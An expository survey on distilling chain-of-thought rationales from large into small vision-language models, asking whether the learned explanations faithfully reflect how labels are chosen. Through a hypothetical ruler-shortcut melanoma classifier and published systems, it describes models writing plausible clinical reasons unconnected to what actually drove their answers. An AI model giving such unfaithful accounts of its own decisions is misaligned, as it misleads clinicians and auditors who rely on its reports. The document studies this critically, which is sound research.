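# Chain-of-thought distillation into small vision-language models, and whether the explanations they learn are faithful

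## What a faithful explanation of an image classification would be

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small AI model on the written reasoning of a larger one. Image classification sorts pictures into categories such as "melanoma" and "harmless mole". In outline, the large model receives an image and writes reasons and a label, and the small model learns to produce similar text for similar images. After training, the small model gives each new picture a label and a few sentences of reasons. Both are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. "Small" means roughly 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

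*Infection-Reasoner* (2026) applies chain-of-thought distillation to photographs of wounds, using a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before classifying the wound as infected or not. *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (2026) applies it to factory inspection, using a 3-billion-parameter model and as few as 24 training images. Part of the appeal is that a nurse or an engineer can read the reasons. But a small model that has learned to imitate a larger model's explanations has not necessarily learned its way of classifying images, and the reasons it gives may have little to do with the label it chooses.

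### How a vision-language model classifies

A typical VLM has three parts, which *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A mapping network converts those features into "visual tokens", a form that a language model can process. The language model then takes the visual tokens together with the words of the prompt and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a text; with the visual tokens $v$ added as a condition, it reads

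$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\, v).$$

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and appends it to the text. Each token can depend on the image and the text so far, but not on later tokens.

A model's classification of an image is a very short text, by default just the name of a class (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*). Because that name may not be on the list of permitted classes, one can instead compute the probability of each permitted name and choose the most probable. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, let the model write freely and then match its words to the class name closest in meaning.

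A rationale is the set of reasons a model writes for its answer, and a chain of thought is a rationale that goes step by step. The model generates the rationale by the same process as the answer, and no separate part of it inspects the decision and reports on it. For example, the same process produces both "melanoma" and "the border is irregular".

Text can also leave out much of what the model has computed. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last-layer features of LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, and it correctly labeled 77.1% of images on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The VLM itself reached at most 47.6% before any further training. This result concerns labels rather than reasons, but it suggests caution in treating a VLM's text as a record of its internal computation.

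### Matching probabilities and imitating text

Distillation began as the matching of probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trained a small network, the student, on the "soft targets" of a large one, the teacher. A soft target is the teacher's whole spread of probability over the possible answers, flattened by a setting called temperature, so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher rated as nearly right. With language models the same thing happens at every token. If $q$ is the teacher's next-token distribution and $p_\theta$ the student's, the quantity to minimise, in the form that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives, is

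$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t D\big(q^{\tau}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p^{\tau}_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, $\tau$ is the temperature and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$.

This requires the teacher's probabilities. With closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, a developer typically gets only the text, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The target $q$ then becomes 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, and the formula reduces to supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example outputs. The student learns to make the teacher's words more probable. *Infection-Reasoner* uses a dataset of this kind, in which each entry contains an image and the teacher's rationale and answer.

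The student therefore receives only the teacher's text about images, not the computation that produced the teacher's answer. It may learn to produce the same text through a different computation.

### The ruler and the border

In a hypothetical case, a small VLM classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. Its training photographs come from a clinic where doctors place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so photographs with a ruler usually show melanoma. The teacher's rationales never mention rulers. They refer to the criteria dermatologists use under the ABCDE rule, which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists as asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving.

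After training, the student is given a photograph of a ragged-edged lesion with a ruler next to it. It writes that the border is irregular, that irregular borders are a sign of melanoma, and that the answer is melanoma. The answer changes to "harmless" if only the ruler is painted out, but stays "melanoma" if the ruler is left in and the border is smoothed. The ruler is a shortcut, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it.

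*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar effect in a classifier already on the market. The study digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, 107 of them benign moles. Without a scale bar, the classifier correctly identified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six scale bars, that figure fell to between 43.9% and zero, where the classifier called every mole malignant. These systems gave no rationales, but a VLM with a dermatologist's vocabulary would have given plausible clinical reasons for the same errors.

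Four properties of a rationale are easy to run together here. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader. It is *true* if its general claims are correct, for instance that irregular borders are a sign of melanoma. It is *grounded* if the visual features it names are really in this image. And it is *faithful* if it reports what the answer actually depended on. Here are four things the classifier might write about the same photograph, with the ruler deciding the answer each time:

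| Rationale | Plausible | True | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The border is irregular, which is a sign of melanoma. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| There is a blue-white veil, which is a sign of melanoma. (This lesion has none.) | yes, until one checks the photograph | yes | no | no |
| The border is irregular, and only melanomas have irregular borders. | to a layperson | no | yes | no |
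| There is a ruler, and in the training photographs rulers went with melanoma. | not as a medical reason | yes | yes | yes |

The only faithful rationale in the table, in the last row, is the one a dermatologist would reject, and a teacher model would rarely write it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations from earlier work and argue for keeping the two strictly apart. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Somebody with the photograph and the rationale can fill in the first three columns of the table, but the fourth requires experiments on the model. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish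 faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model decides.

Published work does mix these things up. *VL-MedGuide* (2025), a system for diagnosing skin disease, presents rationales that cite the ABCDE criteria and tie them to visible features, and treats them as a view of the model's decision-making. It supports this with sample rationales and human trust scores, but the ruler classifier could supply samples just as good. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) is more careful and scores a rationale's match with the image separately from the decision's sensitivity to the rationale. But measuring sensitivity took too much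 computation to grade a whole training set of teacher rationales, so the paper used ratings by people and by GPT-5 instead, and checks that need less computation tend to measure something other than faithfulness.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be strictly faithful on every input, because explanations simplify, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is and on which inputs. For example, the ruler classifier might well judge by the border when there is no ruler in the photograph, and the same sentence about irregular borders would then be faithful.

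### Two paths from image to answer

In a model that writes its rationale before its answer, the image can influence the answer through the rationale or directly, because the visual tokens are still available when the model writes its label. If the ruler influences the answer directly, deleting the sentence about the border does not change the answer from melanoma. In a model that writes its answer first, the rationale cannot influence the answer, because no token can depend on later ones.

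Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express this idea as three conditions, which they test on tasks without images, such as arithmetic and code repair. Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain of thought and $A$ is the answer. For a VLM, $P$ includes the image.

- The chain of thought is *sufficient* if it settles the answer, so that the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
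- It is *complete* if the prompt has almost nothing to add about the answer once the chain of thought is known: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is *necessary* if changing $C$ changes $A$.

They point out that a chain of thought can be necessary and still omit something in the prompt that mattered. The ruler could cause a worse problem. Suppose it makes the student more likely to write "the border is irregular", and those words then determine the answer. The rationale is enough to produce the label, the photograph adds nothing once the rationale is given, and changing the words changes the label. All three conditions hold, but readers of the rationale don't learn about the ruler, because it affected what the student wrote without being mentioned.

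A rationale that affects the answer may not report everything that affected the answer. A post-hoc rationale, which has no influence on the answer, can still be faithful, as when a model chooses its label first and then accurately writes that it relied on the ruler. Researchers therefore test influence by editing the rationale to see whether the answer changes with it, and test faithfulness by planting a hint in the input to see whether the rationale mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) uses hints to study VLMs, partly because a hidden variable may drive both the reasoning and the answer, as the ruler could here.

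One could try to build a model without the direct path. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) examined this approach with T5, a text-only model with 220 million parameters. In the paper's pipeline, one model writes a rationale from the question, and a second sees only that rationale and the answer choices. On a set of commonsense questions, the second model scored 84.8% with rationales written by people but only 53.5% with those from the first model. It scored 62.0% with rationales from a single model that had learned to produce the answer and rationale together. Part of the trouble is that a model can hardly justify a label without first guessing one, and in the skin example the ruler would still influence that guess.

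Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested the joint model. When they added noise to its input, labels and rationales broke down at about the same noise level, and the input words that mattered for the label also mattered for the rationale. The two outputs are clearly associated, which Wiegreffe and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful rationale. That seems right, because a student would pass even if its label and its mention of borders were both based on the ruler.

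### Explaining one's own answer, or another model's

Everything so far concerns a single model that both classifies and explains, as chain-of-thought distillation produces. Other work starts with an existing image classifier that outputs only a label, and uses a second model to explain its decision in words. If the second model simply learns from examples of human explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg see no guarantee that its explanations will be faithful. It may describe the picture without explaining the classifier's decision. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier labels a picture "cat", but an older method gives "cushions" as the explanation because cushions fill much of the frame.

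The remedy is to tie the explainer to the classifier's internals. *CAuSE* (2025) starts the explanation from the classifier's own hidden state. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) finds the direction in the classifier's feature space that corresponds to each candidate phrase and computes how fast the predicted class's score rises along it. For a classifier that relies on rulers, "ruler" should score high and "irregular border" near zero. This score is a proxy, since it depends on a good translation from words to features, but it does measure the classifier's behavior rather than how convincing a reader finds the explanation. A distilled student comes with no such check. The same weights produce its label and its reasons, but nothing in the training text guarantees that the reasons reflect how it chose the label.

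The ruler classifier will send healthy people for biopsies at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, and it may miss melanomas at a clinic that has no rulers. A faithful rationale would reveal the problem on the first photograph containing a ruler, while a fluent paragraph about borders gives an auditor a reason to stop looking. Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation is possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. Audits using other methods have found dependencies like the one on rulers. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes one in which the pinkness of the surrounding skin, or the presence of hair, influenced one or more melanoma classifiers. In a factory, the shortcut might be a shadow or a stain on the conveyor belt, and with 24 training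 images, the stain could easily line up with the defects by chance.

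## How a teacher's reasoning is generated and taught to a small model

Most image datasets contain pictures and labels but no reasons for the labels. In chain-of-thought distillation, a developer has the teacher write a rationale for each labelled image, discards the bad rationales, arranges the rest into training texts and fine-tunes the student on them. The prompt later used with the student can determine whether it writes a rationale at all.

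### From labelled images to training texts

The choice of images determines which shortcuts the student could learn. In the skin example, the rulers are already in the photographs, and no later step removes them. A larger and more varied collection helps against accidental patterns, but not against patterns created by a habit like the clinic's. *OmniThoughtVis* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 3.5 million samples in public datasets and took at most 20,000 from any category to keep a few large sources from dominating.

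The teacher then receives an image, a question and instructions, and the instructions shape the rationale considerably. In *Resource-Limited Joint Multimodal Sentiment Reasoning and Classification*, Shangguan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MulCoT-RD, a system that classifies the sentiment of social media posts containing text and a picture. They prompt the teacher to analyse the text, then the picture, then resolve any conflict between the two, and then conclude. This template requires a passage about the picture even when the text alone makes the sentiment clear. Yue and colleagues require the reasoning to appear between one pair of tags and the final answer between another, so that a program can separate them.

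The developer also decides whether to show the teacher the correct label. If the teacher doesn't see it, the developer can discard the rationales that led to wrong answers. If the teacher does see it, it writes an answer-conditioned rationale, which justifies an answer it did not choose. Shangguan and colleagues use both methods. Their teacher first answers without the label, and they keep its rationale if the answer is right. For the remaining posts, they give the teacher the correct label and ask for reasoning that leads to it. GPT-4o-mini, one of their two teachers, labeled only 49.4% of the Twitter-2015 test posts correctly without this help. If its accuracy on the training posts was similar, it wrote about half of its rationales for that dataset after seeing the label.

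Researchers then filter the teacher's outputs, and a program can easily catch some faults. Shangguan and colleagues rerun the teacher when its output is incomplete or contains an invalid label, up to a retry limit. Yue and colleagues drop any output that lacks the required tags, runs to fewer than 20 or more than 4,000 tokens, repeats itself, or contains restarts, unresolved contradictions or abrupt self-corrections. This removes about 5% of the samples. They concede that self-correction is not always a fault, but found that it often came with malformed or low-confidence reasoning. Their filter may also remove outputs in which the teacher openly wavers between two answers, so the student sees mostly texts that go straight to a conclusion.

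Yue and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, rate every sample from 1 to 5 for task difficulty and for response quality, meaning correctness and completeness. The quality rating was of little use for selection because 91.5% of the samples got the top mark. They therefore chose training data mainly by difficulty, keeping samples rated 4 or 5 for difficulty and then sampling from these for task variety.

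Filtering for correct answers removes rationales that reach a wrong answer, but it does not test whether the features they name are in the image or whether the teacher used them. Suppose the teacher is given an image of a harmless-looking lesion beside a ruler, guesses melanoma, and mentions a blue-white veil that isn't there. The rationale passes if the biopsy found melanoma. With only two classes, a teacher that guessed at random would pass half the time.

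Fine-tuning is routine. To save computing resources, many developers use LoRA, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ beside it, so that the model computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applied LoRA to the language model of a 2-billion-parameter student that answers multiple-choice questions about medical images, and froze the vision encoder. Freezing the encoder saves memory and preserves what it already does well, but it also prevents training from improving the encoder's features. If those features do not capture a faint irregularity in a border, the student can still learn to write "irregular border" whenever something else in the image predicts that the teacher would write it.

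### Three ways to combine a label with its reasons

The training text can keep the label and the rationale apart, put the rationale first, or put the label first. This choice determines whether the rationale can influence the answer. Below, $x$ is the image and question, $r$ is the teacher's rationale, $y$ is the label, and $p_\theta$ denotes the probabilities of a student with weights $\theta$.

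Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, kept the two apart. They worked with T5, a text-only model, and put a marker in front of each input to request either a label or a rationale. The student trains on both tasks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \text{label marker}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(r_i \mid x_i, \text{rationale marker}),$$

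and $\lambda$ sets how much the rationales count. At test time one can request the label alone, which costs no more than using an ordinary classifier. Hsieh and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative, feeding a rationale to the student as extra input, because the large model would then have to write one for every new case.

With separate losses, the student produces the label and the rationale in separate runs, so neither can depend on the other's text. The two tasks do share weights, so learning to write rationales may change how the student classifies, as Hsieh and colleagues hoped. But this general effect of training does not ensure that the rationale a doctor reads beside a particular diagnosis explains it. A skin classifier trained this way could return "melanoma" in one run and describe a textbook harmless mole in the other.

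In the rationale-first arrangement, the student writes one continuous text, and its probability factorises as

$$p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = p_\theta(r \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product. The second factor allows the label to depend both on $r$ and directly on $x$. If the student can predict the label equally well from the image alone, it can ignore the rationale without increasing the loss.

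There is a further catch, which the formula hides. Teachers tend to announce the answer inside the rationale. The sample explanations that Ma and colleagues print all end by naming the correct option, for example "Therefore, the correct answer is C". A student trained on such texts needs only to copy the letter. It helps to split the rationale into a description $d$ and a verdict $v$:

$$p_\theta(d, v, y \mid x) = p_\theta(d \mid x)\; p_\theta(v \mid x, d)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, d, v).$$

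The last factor is close to 1 whenever the label matches the verdict, so the label depends heavily on the rationale, but only because it repeats the verdict. The diagnosis is settled earlier, when the student writes the verdict sentence. The student may base that sentence on its description of the border, or it may predict "melanoma" from the ruler in the image without using the description, and the text would be the same either way.

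The rationales in LiteMedCoT-VL average 147 words, while the answer is a single letter. If every token counts equally, as in ordinary fine-tuning, nearly all of the loss comes from predicting the wording of the rationale. During training, the student predicts the answer after the teacher's rationale, but in use it predicts the answer after its own, which may contain mistakes.

The answer-first arrangement reverses the factors:

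$$p_\theta(y, r \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\; p_\theta(r \mid x, y).$$

*WT5?!* (2020), by Narang and colleagues, used this order in a text-only model, which wrote a label, then the word "explanation", then its reasons. The rationale can depend on the label but, again, cannot affect it. A student that has just written a wrong diagnosis will then write a rationale that supports it, because the rationale supports the label in all its training examples. To save time, users can stop the model after the label without losing accuracy.

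| Arrangement | Loss for one example | Can the label depend on the written rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$, with a different marker for each task | No |
| Rationale-first | $-\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ | Yes, but it can also come directly from the image |
| Answer-first | $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, y)$ | No |

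Rationale-first and answer-first are two factorisations of the same joint distribution. A student that matched the training data perfectly would give each pair of rationale and label the same probability in either order, and its overall probability for a label would be

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

either way. Real students are imperfect, so order can affect accuracy. But how well a student reproduces the teacher's texts is no evidence about which part of its output, if any, depends on which.

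### From text to images

The earliest work used text-only models. In 2022, Magister and colleagues, in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, fine-tuned small models on reasoning from large ones, and Ho and colleagues pursued the same idea that year. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 student on 80% of the data for one benchmark, and it outperformed the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which saw only a few worked examples. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a 220-million-parameter student trained with rationales on an eighth of the data outperformed the same model trained on all of the labels without rationales.

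*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), known as Multimodal-CoT, extended rationale training to images. It trained models of under a billion parameters to answer illustrated science questions in two stages. The first stage generated a rationale from the question and the image features, and the second used that rationale and the original input to produce the answer. The training rationales came with the dataset, so this was not yet distillation from a teacher.

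Zhu, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient End-to-End Visual Document Understanding with Rationale Distillation*, used text-recognition programs, language models and larger multimodal models as teachers. They trained Pix2Struct, a model with 282 million parameters, to predict the teachers' outputs as intermediate texts, along with the answers. On infographics, scanned documents and figures, the student gained 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy with about 1% more computation. They use "rationale" broadly, since the output of a text-recognition program records what is on the page and contains no reasoning for an answer.

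*LLaVA-CoT* (2024) came closer to the current method. GPT-4o wrote about 100,000 answers in four tagged stages (a summary of the task, an image caption, the reasoning and a conclusion), and the developers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on them. That model is somewhat larger than most small VLMs, but later systems apply much the same method to models a fifth its size.

### Current students and their scores

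| System | Teacher | Student | Training data | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteMedCoT-VL | Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 2 billion | 152,603 medical questions, nearly all with explanations | 48.7% to 64.9% on PMC-VQA |
| MulCoT-RD | GPT-4o-mini, or Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion | 3 billion | 6,218 samples for Twitter-2015 with the Qwen teacher | 48.9% to 80.5% on Twitter-2015 |
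| OmniThoughtVis | Qwen-VL-Max | 2, 4 and 8 billion | 500,000 samples from a corpus of 1.8 million | 36.4% to 53.2% on MathVerse, for the 4-billion student |

These large gains explain why people use the method. Training can also help a student catch up with a bigger model. Yue and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student scored 81.6% on AI2D, a test on science diagrams, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.0% without this training. The benefit varies a lot by task. The same student gained 16.8 points on MathVerse, which consists of mathematics problems with figures, but only 0.7 on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. Sorting photographs into categories is probably more like MMBench than MathVerse.

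How much we can learn about a student's reasoning from its score depends on the prompt used at test time. Yue and colleagues prompted their students to think first and extracted the answer from its tags, so the rationale could have influenced the answer. Ma and colleagues trained their student to write an explanation and then an answer, but tested it with a prompt that demands a single letter and forbids reasoning. They compared the model's scores for A, B, C and D at the next position and took the highest, so the student achieved its 64.9% without writing an explanation.

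Practice at explaining may still have improved the student's direct answers, as Hsieh and colleagues hoped. The student scored 54.2% when fine-tuned on answers alone, without captions, and 60.5% when trained with image captions. Training on the teacher's explanations raised the score by another 4.4 points, though the comparison is not clean because the prompt for that training refers only to the image. Ma and colleagues take the gain as evidence that reasoning ability transferred, but none of the answers they counted could have depended on a written reason. The benchmark score therefore doesn't show how accurate the student would be if a clinic switched the explanations on, or whether its reasons could be trusted.

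MulCoT-RD has an extra model between teacher and student. GPT-4o-mini is closed and supplies no probabilities for the student to match, so Shangguan and colleagues first train an assistant, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the teacher's rationales. The assistant then supplies soft targets, which brings back the older form of distillation. The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.7\,\big(0.2\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{hard}}_{\text{label}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{hard}}_{\text{rationale}}\big) + 0.3\,\big(0.2\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{soft}}_{\text{label}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{soft}}_{\text{rationale}}\big).$$

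The "hard" terms score the student on the actual labels and rationales, and the "soft" terms measure how far its probabilities are from the assistant's. The student learns labels and rationales as separate tasks, as in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, and the label task trains it to predict sentiment directly from the post. The assistant also writes new rationales, and those that reach the correct label go into the student's training set. For Twitter-2015, with GPT-4o-mini as teacher, this expands the training set from 3,179 samples to 6,166, so nearly half of the rationales the student learns from were written by an assistant that was itself trained to imitate the teacher.

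The student scores 80.5% on Twitter-2015, while its teacher, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores 59.5% without training on the task. Shangguan and colleagues plausibly attribute the teacher's lower score to that lack of training. Much of the student's classification skill therefore comes from the dataset's labels, because the teacher was much weaker at the task. The student learned its style of explanation from a model that would often have chosen a different label on its own. The rule it learned from the labels need not match the reasons it learned from the teacher.

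An ablation in the same work, a test that removes one component, gives reason for worry. When Shangguan and colleagues left out the pictures, accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, so a model can evidently do nearly as well from the text alone. The full model may still use the pictures, but the image analysis in every rationale suggests that they matter more than the accuracy figures indicate.

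### What developers measure about the rationales

Accuracy is easy to measure, and the developers of all three systems concentrate on it. Their checks on the rationales are much thinner.

Ma and colleagues report that the teacher wrote explanations for 152,601 of the 152,603 training questions, each 5 to 438 words long. They acknowledge that no clinician reviewed the explanations, and they describe no filter for correctness. The appendix includes the student's prompts but not the teacher's, so it is hard to tell whether the teacher was given the correct answers. If it was not, the training data presumably included wrong explanations.

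Ma and colleagues also removed the image to test whether models depend on it. Before distillation, the 2-billion-parameter model's score fell from 48.7% to 32.9%, so it had been using the images. They left the distilled student out of this test because fine-tuning may change how much a model relies on images rather than text, but that possibility is a good reason to test it. They conclude in the abstract that the model relies on image content, but the experiment supports this only for models that had not been distilled.

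PMC-VQA, the benchmark Ma and colleagues used, also allows a shortcut, because the correct option is B or C for 73.5% of the training questions. They report that accuracy after fine-tuning was 71.6% on questions whose answer is C and 31.1% on those whose answer is D. Weighted by the number of test questions, their figures for the four letters average 54.2%, so they appear to describe the student trained on answers alone, which had learned to favour certain letters. The teacher's explanations discuss lesions and tissue and never mention how often C is correct, so a student that kept this bias after distillation would have no way of learning to mention it.

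Shangguan and colleagues compared the student's own rationales with the teacher's. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists. The student scored between 90.0% and 92.2% across the four datasets, which they describe as strong semantic alignment. Emotion-LLaMA, an earlier and larger system, scored between 84.7% and 87.6% on the same measure, so only a narrow part of the scale separates the two systems. Texts of the same genre about the same post will resemble each other whatever the quality of their reasoning. The researchers also counted overlapping words and phrases and measured variety of wording.

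A perfect score for similarity to the teacher would show only that the student writes what the teacher would have written. Scoring similarity could even penalize faithful explanations, since a student that accurately described its own shortcut would lose points for writing something the teacher never wrote.

OmniThoughtVis rates the teacher's outputs for difficulty and quality, but evaluates the students by their final answers on nine benchmarks. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher, the rater and the students all come from the Qwen family, so a bias they share could pass through every stage. They ask readers to rely mainly on the objective benchmark results.

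### Teachers that hide their reasoning

So far, the teacher's rationale has been whatever it wrote when prompted. Many of the strongest models now produce a long chain of thought before they answer, but their providers withhold it and typically show users the answer and a short summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls this text "protected reasoning" and defines it as the model's internal record for working through a task. One motive for withholding it is to prevent copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes chains of thought as a prime target for distillation and warns that distilled models may lack the original's safety measures.

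OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, compares training on a teacher's full reasoning with training on summaries of it. The experiment covered coding and cybersecurity and involved no images. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model on the full reasoning and another on only the summaries. Both then received a little reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens, the model trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, against 26.2% for the model trained on summaries. It also led on a second security test, by 38.4% to 30.6%. But with only about 16,000 tokens, the model trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, by 18.0% to 13.6%.

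OpenAI concludes that protecting the full reasoning limits how much capability others can copy. The reversal may be more relevant to image classification. A small VLM that writes a paragraph before its label uses a few hundred tokens, so it may lose little by learning from summaries, though one experiment in a very different field is limited evidence for this.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, went further and left out the teacher's reasoning entirely. They also used text-only models, on tasks that take many steps. Their student trains on the teacher's actions, with the space for reasoning left empty, while an additional loss keeps it close to its original behaviour. At test time they switch the student's reasoning back on, and it reasons in its own style but acts more like the teacher. Learning from the actions of Qwen3.6-27B raised a 4-billion-parameter student's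 success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks carried out through apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space raised it to 35%. With the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna as teacher, and the summaries that its provider returns, it reached 48%.

The gain from summaries suggests that including reasons in the training data helps. But the student also learned some of the teacher's behaviour from examples that contained no reasoning, and later wrote reasoning that nobody had taught it to connect with that behaviour. It may well use this reasoning when it acts, but we can't tell from the success rates. They do show that a student can learn what to do and what to write from separate sources.

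Hidden reasoning also affects which reasons a student can learn to disclose. Suppose a closed teacher is shown the lesion beside the ruler, and its hidden reasoning includes the point that doctors tend to measure moles that worry them, so melanoma is more likely. Both the summary and an explanation written on request might mention only the irregular border. The student would then learn the diagnosis and the border from this example, but not the reasoning about the ruler.

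## Rationales written by a teacher that already knows the answer

In Rao's July 2026 work on factory inspection, GPT-4.1 received each training image with its correct label and wrote a visual justification of that label, so the teacher never had to classify anything. Rao then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the results. Each of the four tasks had only 18 to 30 labelled images.

Showing the teacher the label ensures that every rationale supports the right class. On the hardest task, frontier models scored as low as 24.1%, so most of the rationales they wrote unaided would have supported the wrong one. One task uses X-ray images of welds. If an image is labeled "porosity", which means pockets of gas trapped in the metal, the teacher can write that the image contains small, dark, rounded spots, that gas pockets look like this, and that the defect is therefore porosity. This explanation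 reads well whether or not the teacher could have told this weld from a cracked one without the label.

### What Rao's comparisons establish

Rao trained students with and without rationales, using four random seeds for each task. The students trained with rationales scored higher in all 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and the average gain ranged from 1.7 to 4.4 points depending on the task. But four runs per task is a small sample, and the gain had a p-value below 0.05 on only one task, which concerns the microstructure of materials.

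Rationales also add training, which might explain the gain, so Rao trained another student on the bare labels repeated four times to equalize the training budget. On the microstructure task, the only one with a statistically clear improvement, this student scored 70.8%, while the student trained with rationales scored 68.8%. These scores weigh against Rao's conclusion from the experiment that the quality of the reasoning, not the additional training steps, produced the improvement. The two-point difference may be noise, but even with equal scores, the extra training could account for the whole gain on this task.

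A student whose teacher had not seen the labels was 17.8 points less accurate, which Rao attributes to wrong reasoning. But that teacher's outputs also contained wrong labels, which lower any classifier's accuracy. The teacher was different too. Isolating the effect of the reasoning would require keeping the teacher and the correct labels fixed and changing only the rationales.

The students may not have written rationales when Rao scored them. During training, the bare labels came with an instruction to reply in JSON, a format for structured data, and the test prompt contains the same instruction. A student that had learned to associate that instruction with bare labels would output the label immediately, as LiteMedCoT-VL did when prompted to answer with a single letter. The gain would then come from having practised explanations during training, and no answer would have depended on a written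 rationale. Rao did not test whether the rationales were faithful.

On the weld images, the student outperformed its teacher, GPT-4.1, by 10 points after training on 24 examples. The teacher's descriptions may have directed the student toward useful features, but the information about which weld had which defect came from the labels.

### Earlier uses of the answer as a hint

The idea is older than small VLMs. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations from crowd workers, who saw each multiple-choice question with the correct answer marked. They then trained GPT, an early language model, to write similar explanations either from the question and choices alone, which they called reasoning, or with the answer as well, which they called rationalization. In their view, rationalizations could not be considered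 commonsense reasoning, although they might make a model easier to interpret.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a text-only model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, as its own teacher. GPT-J wrote rationales for a set of problems, and the researchers kept those that led to correct answers. Where it failed, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had it try again. They then removed the hint from the training text, so the model trained on the rationale as if it had written it unaided. The removal is necessary because there is no hint at test time, but it means the training text omits what the rationale's conclusion most obviously depended on.

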